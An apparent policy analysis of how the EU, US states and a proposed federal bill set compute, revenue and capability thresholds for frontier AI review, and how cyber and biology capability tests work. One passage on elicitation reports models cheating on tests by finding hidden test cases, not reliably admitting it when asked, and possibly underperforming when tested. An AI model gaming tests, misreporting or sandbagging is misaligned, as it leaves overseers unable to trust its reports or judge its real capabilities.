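The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". These models have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception.

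The EU rule is in principle based on capability, with compute as the usual evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have a large impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

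California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and must report serious incidents. Only the large ones must publish a company-wide plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as the law's core requirement. Newsom signed SB 53 three months after receiving the expert report. The law follows the group's advice not to rely on compute alone, but the measure it adds, revenue, reflects company size.

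The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, along with some models distilled from them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought its main thresholds into line with California's 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Both states place duties only on developers. California's earlier bill SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

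Illinois was the third state to act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes SB 315 as a frontier model safety bill that had recently passed when the US order appeared in June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 315, along with SB 53 and RAISE, as a "closely related" state statute. SB 315's coverage probably follows California's, but a developer near the threshold should check the definitions in the enacted text.

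The FRONTIER Act grew out of the 269-page Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that drew opposition from the House Democratic Commission on AI within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The new bill has three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
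- A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. It must publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. It must also retain a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety work continuously.

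The financial tests are lower than they look because they are totals over 36 months. The middle tier requires an average of only about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in AI spending a year, and the top tier about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion. A developer must pass both tests to enter a higher tier, so a laboratory with no revenue stays in the lowest tier however much it spends. The lowest tier has no size test, so Franklin's description of the bill as covering "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models fits the top tier but not the whole bill. The bill would also allow emergency orders that could reach developers in every tier.

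| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | The Commission can designate models on other grounds | In force; duties began in August 2025 and Commission enforcement in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for full duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for full duties | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
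| Illinois SB 315 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Passed by the legislature; the FRONTIER Act's sponsors list it as a statute |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending for the two higher tiers | A bill in the House |

Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). AI legislation has moved slowly in the House, where none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If enacted, it would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency,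 audits and incident reports, which is most of what the state laws do.

### Anthropic's proposal and the exemption for smaller developers

In a July 2026 post, Amodei called for mandatory testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", before release. The tests would look for cyber and biological risks, and for alignment risks, meaning that a model might act against the intentions of its developer or users. He wrote that testing should settle whether open-weight models pose a greater risk, and that a testing scheme would work only if it were global and included China. The post does not define "sufficiently capable" or specify who would run the tests.

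Amodei welcomed proposals from others in the industry that would test the most capable models while "exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and academia, entirely". On that wording, start-ups are only examples of who makes less capable models, so a start-up whose model crossed the threshold would have to submit it for testing. Mishcon de Reya summarised the proposal as testing by capability threshold "with smaller developers exempt", which suggests that the exemption depends on the developer's size.

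The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic has asked for a size exemption elsewhere. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, published in July 2025, called for "appropriate exemptions for smaller developers". It suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that meet two conditions:

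- They develop models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.
- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeats these figures. The June framework mentions a capability threshold only as something that "may make sense" later, if the compute needed to train dangerous models falls. In June the company proposed a detailed rule based on compute and company size, and a month later its chief executive endorsed a principle based on capability. Both cover Anthropic and OpenAI, but only the July principle covers a small company with a dangerous model.

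With an exemption for smaller developers, the government reviews a model only if its capability and its developer's size are both above set thresholds. This brings back all the weaknesses of using revenue or spending as a threshold. Officials must decide whose accounts to add together, and a company can have reasons to keep its recorded revenue or spending low. A model could be exempt in December and need a review in January, without becoming any more dangerous, because its developer had a good year or was bought by a larger company.

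The size test in Anthropic's June rule requires either high revenue or high spending, while the test for the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers requires both. A laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year and sells nothing would meet the first test but not the second.

Anthropic has an interest in mandatory testing because it sells closed models, and the requirement would fall on open-weight competitors that currently release models without testing. Mishcon de Reya notes that a rich laboratory can comply with such a rule more easily than a small open-source team can. The firm nevertheless regards a capability threshold with an exemption as a genuine attempt to meet that objection, and thinks AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone. The June rule would also apply to Anthropic, and under either proposal the company would face more testing than most of its critics.

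### Five developers under each rule

The five developers in this example are invented. Each developer's revenue and AI spending have stayed the same for the past three years, and each offers its model in the EU and the United States. The last column assumes that officials have a reliable cyber test and have set a threshold.

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Annual revenue | Annual AI spending | Release | Above the cyber threshold? |
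|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | 5 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $15 billion | Closed | Yes |
| Rich laboratory without revenue | 2 × 10²⁶ | None | $1.5 billion | Closed | Yes |
| 50-person laboratory with a distilled model | 3 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | $30 million | Closed | Yes |
| Large open-weight publisher | 5 × 10²⁵ | $900 million | $1.2 billion | Open-weight | Yes |
| Fine-tuner | 10²² added to another company's model of 2 × 10²⁶ | $5 million | $2 million | Closed | No |

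The next table applies each rule to them. The row for state laws shows who owes the full duties, assuming Illinois uses the same figures as California and New York. The second-to-last row uses the size test from Anthropic's June framework as the exemption. The last row resembles the reported August framework but leaves out its vague condition that a model be "state of the art".

| Rule | Leading laboratory | Rich, no revenue | 50-person laboratory | Open-weight publisher | Fine-tuner |
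|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Only if designated | Yes | No |
| State laws, full duties | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Top tier | Lowest tier | No | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic's June framework | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Capability alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capability with a size exemption | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Capability, closed models only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

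Every rule covers leading laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The rules differ almost entirely in which other developers they cover, so a designer who thinks only about the leading laboratories will see little difference between the rules.

Under a revenue test, the rich laboratory avoids the full state duties because it sells nothing, even though it has a dangerous model and plenty of money for compliance. California and the FRONTIER Act would still require transparency and incident reports from it. If a capability rule used the FRONTIER Act's two-part size test as its exemption, the laboratory would avoid review entirely.

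The open-weight publisher falls between the European and American compute thresholds. It trained its model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU Act covers it, while the American laws would let it double its training compute before any duties applied. A capability threshold covers it, unless the rule applies only to closed models. Two governments could therefore reach opposite results for the same model with the same test score, without either showing favouritism.

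The FRONTIER Act is ambiguous about the fine-tuner. The bill counts compute from "the original training run" together with later modifications that "the developer" makes to an earlier model. On one reading, the fine-tuner now has a model of slightly more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations and belongs in the lowest tier. On another, it did not train that model and is responsible only for its own 10²² operations. If the first reading is right, a two-person company that adapts a large open-weight model for a dental practice could owe federal transparency reports. The European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

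The 50-person laboratory is the hardest case. Its model is above the cyber threshold, but no rule with a compute or size test covers it unless the Commission designates it. The harm an attacker could do with the model doesn't depend on the size of the laboratory that built it. But a rule based on capability alone would require the same full review from this laboratory as from the leading one, and that review could take up much of its staff's time.

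### Testing many models and reviewing few

A hybrid rule uses two measures in sequence. The first is easy to check, such as compute or AI spending, and determines which developers must have their models tested. The test results then determine which models the government reviews. Officials therefore do not have to test every model, and a developer that has spent heavily on a harmless model can leave the process after the test.

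If the trigger is 10²⁵ FLOP, including the compute used to train any model that the developer has modified, officials in the example would test the leading laboratory, the rich laboratory, the open-weight publisher and the fine-tuner. The first three would go on to a review. The fine-tuner would score below the threshold and launch its product. This is better than a compute rule that imposes the same duties on all four, if the test is quick and cheap.

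The EU Act already works somewhat like a hybrid rule, since it presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have high capabilities but lets a developer argue otherwise. A hybrid rule would instead test every model above the trigger, so developers whose models score low would not have to argue for an exception.

The main weakness is that the government reviews only models that pass both stages. If the first stage misses a capable model, better tests in the second won't catch it. The 50-person laboratory used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so officials would never test its model. If open-weight and distilled models keep getting more ability from less compute, more of the dangerous models will also go untested.

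Lowering the trigger to 10²⁴ FLOP would bring this laboratory in. But a training run of that size costs only about $1.4 million at the chip price used earlier, so the trigger would also cover a very large number of companies and universities, most of them with harmless models. Testing would no longer be cheap for them or for the government.

Regulators could also require testing of distilled models under a separate rule. New York's 2025 version of the RAISE Act included models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The 50-person laboratory's training run would have fallen just below that line, at about $4.2 million. The laboratory would have been exempt anyway, because the same version covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A rule for distilled models also depends on proving where a model's abilities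 came from, which nobody has done for GLM-5.2. A developer that broke a rival's terms of service by distilling its model has good reason not to disclose it.

A power to designate models, like the Commission's, avoids the question of origin. Officials could call in any model that seemed unusually capable, whatever it cost to train. But they would first need a reason to suspect it, and with a small developer that reason may come only after release, which is too late for an open-weight model. A designer could also require every developer of a general-purpose model to run a short automated test itself, with a full test for models that score high. This would cost a small firm little and give officials some warning. Developers could easily cheat on the short test, so it would mainly help with honest developers that don't realise how capable their model is.

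Whichever route a designer adds, officials need to be able to lower the compute trigger as training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act would require the responsible official to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when reviewing the thresholds, but would allow that official only to raise them, not lower them.

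## Testing whether a model is above the threshold

Outsiders can't see how the NSA decides from test results which models are above the threshold, because its benchmark under the June order is classified. But AI companies, government institutes and private testers have published many of their own methods and scores. They generally start by naming a harm and choosing tasks to represent it. They then get the model to perform as well as it can, compare the results with those of human experts or earlier models, and decide what to do if the evidence is unclear.

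### A cyber test from start to finish

Testing needs a more specific definition of harm than "helps hackers", which also applies to a search engine. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability more exactly. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Testers can build tasks from this definition, although people can still disagree about which systems count as well defended.

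*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, found capability thresholds in nine of 12 company policies, each worded differently. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks how much more harm people with low to medium resources could do with the model than without any generative AI. An industry-wide rule would need a single definition so that results could be compared across companies.

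The next step is to choose the tasks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading laboratories, describes three approaches. Testers can compare a new model with an older one on general benchmarks, which is quick and is often enough to show that a weak model is below the threshold. They can test the model on a "bottleneck" skill, one that would-be attackers usually lack. They can also simulate much of an attack from beginning to end.

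Testers measure a model's cyber capability with short tasks and full simulations. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grades its short tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them, from a technical background with little security knowledge to more than ten years in the field. Only eight of the 70 tasks in its July comparison were at the highest level, so a threshold set at that level would depend on very few tasks. The Chrome test used on Kimi K3 was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that records how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into control of the target.

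The simulations are called cyber ranges. The Last Ones, the range on which Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, contains a route that its designers planted for the attacker to find. Zero Energy, a newer range, has stronger security and no planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model in July, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was defending the network. Officials would need more evidence than these results if a threshold concerned well-defended companies.

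Chance also affects the results. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, another ten attempts would produce no completions about 35% of the time, whereas 50 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one. Under a rule that covered any model able to complete the range, Kimi K3's status could depend on luck and on how many attempts the testers made. The rule should therefore state both the success rate that counts and the number of attempts.

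Testers can deal with uncertainty by gathering more evidence, as OpenAI did after judging that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI then classified the model as Critical before releasing it. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may choose to err toward testing too many models near a threshold, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test. This is a reasonable policy for a company that bears the cost of its own caution, but the developer bears much of the cost when a government is cautious.

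### Biology, where testers can't run the attack

Nobody can safely test a model by letting it help a novice make a dangerous virus, so biology testers usually check whether it can help with the steps that hold novices back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) addresses the risk that a model could help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI believes that one of the main obstacles for novices is practical laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge that experienced scientists use when an experiment goes wrong, so it tests whether the model can find and correct faults in laboratory work.

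One test has 322 questions written by virologists. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists several statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks all the true ones and no false ones. Thirty-six experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its cutoff at 31%, roughly the score an expert would need to beat 80% of the others. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. Another test asks for written answers to 108 questions about faulty procedures. The model scored 41.36% on it, below a cutoff of 54% based on 19 scientists with doctorates.

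Safety training makes these scores harder to interpret, because a model that refuses a question may know the answer. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper estimate. This raises the two scores to 63.11% and 45.37%, which are still below their lines. For a model that scored just below a line, how refusals are counted could decide the result.

The model scored above the threshold on three of the four tests for novice assistance, and OpenAI treated it as "High" capability, the level below Critical. OpenAI called this a precaution and said further studies of people doing real laboratory work might change the conclusion. The caution is justified because answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out. A model may also beat experts on written tests without removing other obstacles, such as getting materials.

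*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails and recorded 68.3% on an advanced bioengineering test, against 59.7% for GPT-5.5. Those scores suggest that the newer model knows more biology, but comparing them doesn't show whether either model is dangerous. A threshold therefore needs an expert baseline or some other link to the harm.

### Unequal effort gives unequal scores

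Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance they can from a model, through prompts, tools or further training. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. A patient attacker would correct those mistakes, so officials can learn little about the risk from a low score on a careless test.

A model's measured capability depends heavily on how many tokens testers let it use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this effect with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's short cyber tasks, the horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

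Suppose a rule sets the threshold at eight hours and two developers have identical models of this kind. One tests with 2.5 million tokens and reports a horizon of two hours, while the other tests with 50 million and reports 14 hours. Only the more careful developer faces a review. A rule that relies on self-testing therefore rewards weak testing unless it specifies how thoroughly developers must test.

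A low token limit affects the hardest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer also need more tokens. AISI found that no model could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. It also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit most understates the abilities of the models that officials most want to identify.

Skilled staff matter as well as tokens. Someone has to build the software that lets the model use hacking tools, work out why attempts stall, and reduce the refusals that hide what the model can do. Leading laboratories have teams for this. A small laboratory may have one engineer working on it part-time, and its score will probably be too low. A low score may spare the laboratory a review at first, but it can leave the laboratory unprepared if officials test the model properly a week before launch.

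Money doesn't explain all the differences between companies. In METR's comparison, seven of the 12 company policies included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests. Nvidia's and xAI's policies were among the five that didn't, though both companies can afford good testers. A company may do more in practice than its policy requires, but a government that accepts self-tests can't assume that it does.

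Poor testing can also make a score too high. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could work on its own for 11.3 hours if shortcuts such as finding hidden test cases counted as failures, and for more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. AISI reports that every model it tested for such cheating tried it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Testers therefore need to inspect how a model got its answers, and a rule needs to specify which methods count. Models may also underperform when tested.

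Equal effort is hard to define. Giving each model the same number of tokens would ignore differences in price. At the prices UK AISI listed in July, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker with a fixed budget could use about 70 times as many tokens with the cheaper model. AISI is developing another approach, in which testers raise the token limit until the model stops reaching harder tasks. This would suit models of any price, but *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no such plateau on two cyber ranges. Testers would still have to choose a maximum, preferably based on what a serious attacker could afford.

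### Companies, governments or licensed testers

Developers know their own models best and can test them early in training, but they have a reason to prefer a low score if a high one means a review. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, given the record in other industries. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from mandatory audits. Even so, their objection applies strongly to a test that decides whether the company faces further scrutiny. Self-tests work better as an early warning, with someone else deciding whether the model is above the threshold.

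The simplest way to equalise testing effort is to have a government team use the same tasks, tools and limits for every company. But the team needs similar access to every model. When CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 in July, they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for other models. They also switched off system-level safeguards on the American closed models to measure the most those models could do. UK AISI says its results for open-weight models are probably underestimates because it made no special effort to improve those models' performance.

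How fair the American scheme can be will also depend on testers' access to models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part. If some companies provide engineers to help and a version without safeguards, while others provide only the public service, scores on a shared benchmark won't be comparable. Government testers can also run out of time. The British institute could not complete all its planned tests of how easily monitors could oversee GPT-6 Astra.

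Under a licensing scheme, the government would approve private firms to run the tests. This could give a small developer access to specialists it could not hire itself, although somebody would have to pay them. Private testers can still reach different results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the security firm's 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither solved any in the hardest group. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's own experts got a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours, while Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. The testers used different targets, so neither result disproves the other. But if one of them had made the official decision alone, the choice of tester might have changed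 the outcome.

Test conditions can differ even when the same company supplies the models. OpenAI said in August that the British institute had deliberately given OpenAI's models internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, while Irregular had meant to keep its tests offline. A licence would need to specify in advance the rules on internet access, token limits, the number of attempts and how shortcuts are treated. Brundage and colleagues also recommend accreditation, disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor.

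Either government or licensed testers can do the testing if they follow one protocol and developers can contribute prompts and tools that improve their models' performance. Testers should then try any generally useful technique on every company's model. Otherwise, a developer that helps testers be thorough will get a higher capability score than one that doesn't.

### Forty models, four of them above the line

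Even a fair and reasonably accurate test can flag many models by mistake. Suppose officials test 40 models in a year, and four are above the threshold. The test is right 90% of the time, both for models above the threshold and for models below it.

Suppose four of 40 models are above the threshold, and a test classifies models on either side of it correctly 90% of the time. On average, the test flags 3.6 of the four models above the threshold and wrongly flags 3.6 of the 36 below it. Half of the flags are therefore wrong, because models below the threshold greatly outnumber those above it.

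A test can falsely flag only models that are below the threshold. Their developers are more likely to be followers and smaller laboratories than OpenAI or Anthropic, whose best models would probably be above any threshold that officials set. In practice, the test might falsely flag a model just below the threshold nearly half the time, but it would almost never flag a very weak one.

A second, more careful test of the flagged models would help. If it is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the first test's, the average results are as follows.

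| Stage | Models truly above the line | Models truly below the line |
|---|---:|---:|
| All models tested | 4 | 36 |
| Flagged by the first test | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Still flagged after the second test | 3.42 | 0.18 |

After the second test, only about one flag in 20 is wrong. But officials also miss more dangerous models, because a model is flagged only if it tests above the threshold both times. They miss an average of 0.4 dangerous models after the first test and 0.58 after the second. Missing a dangerous open-weight model could be a permanent mistake.

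Officials can miss fewer models by making the first test more sensitive. Suppose it catches 99% of the models above the threshold but also flags 30% of those below it. About 15 models then go to the second test instead of about seven. After the second test, the average number of missed models falls to 0.24, and about one in eight of the remaining flags is wrong. More developers face a second test, but far fewer face an unnecessary full review than under the original single test.

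These figures depend on the second test making different mistakes from the first. If the first test flagged a model because the model had found a shortcut in the tasks, repeating those tasks would probably flag it again. The second test should use new tasks and, preferably, a different team. Officials should also avoid treating the first flag as a finding, because if they published it, a small developer could lose customers over an error that a second test would have corrected within days.

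The hybrid rule from the previous section would also reduce false positives. If a compute trigger removed 20 of the harmless models before testing, the original test would wrongly flag 1.6 models on average instead of 3.6.

### Public and classified benchmarks

A developer can use a public benchmark to test its model months before launch and estimate whether officials will want to review it. Outsiders can also find mistakes in the questions or the scoring. Public benchmarks are especially useful to a small company that has no regular contact with the government. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such benchmark, DualChem, which Scale AI published in October to help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry.

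Developers can train for a public test, sometimes by accident, because the answers may be in data they collected from the internet. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Worried that the model might have seen the material, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recently publicized serious flaws in the same Chrome engine. The model scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so prior exposure may not explain the whole difference. But officials who had relied on the public score would have had a much less useful picture of the model's ability.

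Public tests also become less useful as models improve. A benchmark on which several models score 100% can't show which of them is the most dangerous. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported this problem in July, before the August framework. A test can still work as a threshold after the best models have mastered it, if models near the threshold get a wide range of scores.

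A classified benchmark makes it much harder for developers to deliberately train a model for the test. It also lets officials use real weaknesses that would be dangerous to publish. But a developer can't predict the result of a test it has never seen or challenge a mistake in it, and testers do make mistakes. The British institute made a set-up error on Zero Energy that helped the model. OpenAI corrected its model's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing them because it had configured the test wrongly. Outsiders know about both errors because the testers disclosed them. A similar error in a classified test could put a company under review, and the company might never learn why.

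Secrecy may also favour companies that officials test often. If testers send their questions to a model running on its developer's computers, the developer may be able to see them. A leading laboratory reviewed several times a year could learn a good deal about the benchmark that a newcomer would not know. Testers can reduce this advantage by running the model on government computers and changing the questions regularly.

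A better arrangement is to publish the definition of the harm, the scoring rules, how much effort testers will make and some sample tasks, but keep the test questions secret. Developers could then estimate their results without training for the exact test. In July, NIST announced something similar, the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Officials could publish old questions after replacing them so that outsiders could check past decisions.

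Companies also need a way to contest a result without seeing questions that are still in use. A separate team with the necessary clearance could examine the test records and repeat the test with new tasks. Without such a procedure, a developer whose model was below the threshold but wrongly flagged by a classified benchmark would have to accept the result on trust.

### Signs that a test is failing

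Two qualified teams that follow the same protocol may get somewhat different results, but they should usually agree on whether a model is above the threshold. If they often disagree, the protocol leaves too much to the testers' skill or judgement. Officials could check this by giving a few models to two teams each year without telling either team the other's result.

Another warning sign is a cluster of scores just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 points, and 12 developers report scores of 45 to 49 while only one reports a score of 50 to 54. Developers may be limiting their tests or training their models to stay below 50. The cluster may also have an innocent explanation, such as several products using the same underlying model. Officials can find out by retesting those models with new tasks and more effort.

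A third sign is that officials repeatedly reclassify models after release. Sometimes they do so because the model itself has changed. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview before release and later tested a newer version with the same name. The newer version did better and was the first model to complete both of the cyber ranges the institute had at the time. If completing both had been the threshold, only the newer version would have crossed it. A rule should therefore require a new test after a significant update, even if the model's name stays the same.

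In other cases, the model stays the same but users find better prompts or build better tools. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for such improvements or giving test results an expiry date. Officials should record why each reclassification happened. If most reclassifications happen because of better prompts or tools, the original tests were too weak, and other models that the same testers cleared may need retesting.

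## Setting the level and keeping it current

Once officials have a reliable test, they have to choose the score that triggers a review and decide whether that score should change as models improve. A fixed threshold covers more developers every year, including smaller ones, because developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach the same capability level. A relative threshold depends on the distance from the best current models, so it rises as they improve. This keeps review focused on the leading developers, but officials stop reviewing abilities they considered dangerous a year earlier.

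The Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. If the review threshold were fixed at Fable 5's level, officials would still review an equally capable model in 2028. If the threshold instead trailed the best models by a year, they would stop reviewing such models in about June 2027, even if the systems that Fable 5 could attack were no better defended by then.

Brundage and colleagues argue that the most capable systems particularly need rigorous auditing because new risks are the least understood. This is a good reason to review the newest models, but year-old abilities can still be dangerous. An attacker who uses a model to break into a hospital's network does the same damage whether that model ranks first in the world or fifteenth.

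### Two definitions of the frontier

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The forum wrote this definition to decide who could join, and made it broad so that more companies could contribute to its work. A broad definition does little harm in a membership rule, but in a review rule it makes more developers wait for approval or testing.

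Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. A system here is a model together with the software and tools around it. They propose auditing whole companies and mostly leave out open-weight models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale of general ability, offers a way to try out both definitions. On 5 December 2026, the best model that had been out for a year was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with a score of 153.1. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, eight developers had a model that scored higher: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about one point short, so its stronger successor, GLM-5.3, would probably qualify. Mistral and Nvidia were at least ten points short.

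On 11 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro will have been out for a year, and the threshold will jump to 155.1. A developer whose model scores 154 would need a review if it launched on 10 December but not if it waited two days. Meta's and DeepSeek's best models in the September data would still exceed the threshold by only about a tenth of a point, far less than the index's margin of error.

The index also changes when Epoch AI adds new results. Meta's first Muse Spark model scored 155.1 in the data from around the start of June and 152.6 in the September data. If the threshold were Gemini 3 Pro's score, the model would count as a frontier model on the earlier figures but not on the later ones, although Meta had not changed it. A government using such an index would need to freeze one version for each round of decisions.

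A model that only equals last year's best counts as frontier under Brundage and colleagues' definition but not under the forum's. The forum's 12-month period starts only when a model is widely deployed, so a leading laboratory that restricts its best model to selected partners delays the next rise in the threshold and keeps its rivals under review for longer.

Both definitions work badly if progress slows. If no developer beat today's best model for a year, only that model would still meet the forum's definition, however dangerous the others were. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems within their definition. They also note that a specialised model could be dangerous but score poorly on general benchmarks, and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks.

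### How fast ability spreads

The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Earlier kinds of model improved by about 6 points a year. Progress may have sped up again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, about 6 points above Epoch's trend line.

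Open-weight models are the clearest evidence of how quickly others catch up, because anyone can test them. Epoch found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, however, 8 points is about seven months of progress. A rule covering models "within 8 points" of the leader could therefore cover different developers from one covering models "within four months", so a designer has to specify which measure to use.

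The newest comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses a different index. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a closed model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until the next one, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's had reached 93 days by 3 December. Launch-day figures therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they usually are. Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

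Researchers disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. A closed laboratory jumps ahead at the start of each era, and others then work out how it did so. The paper finds that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) also describes a gap that resets with every round of releases. It uses the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate the gap at about 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

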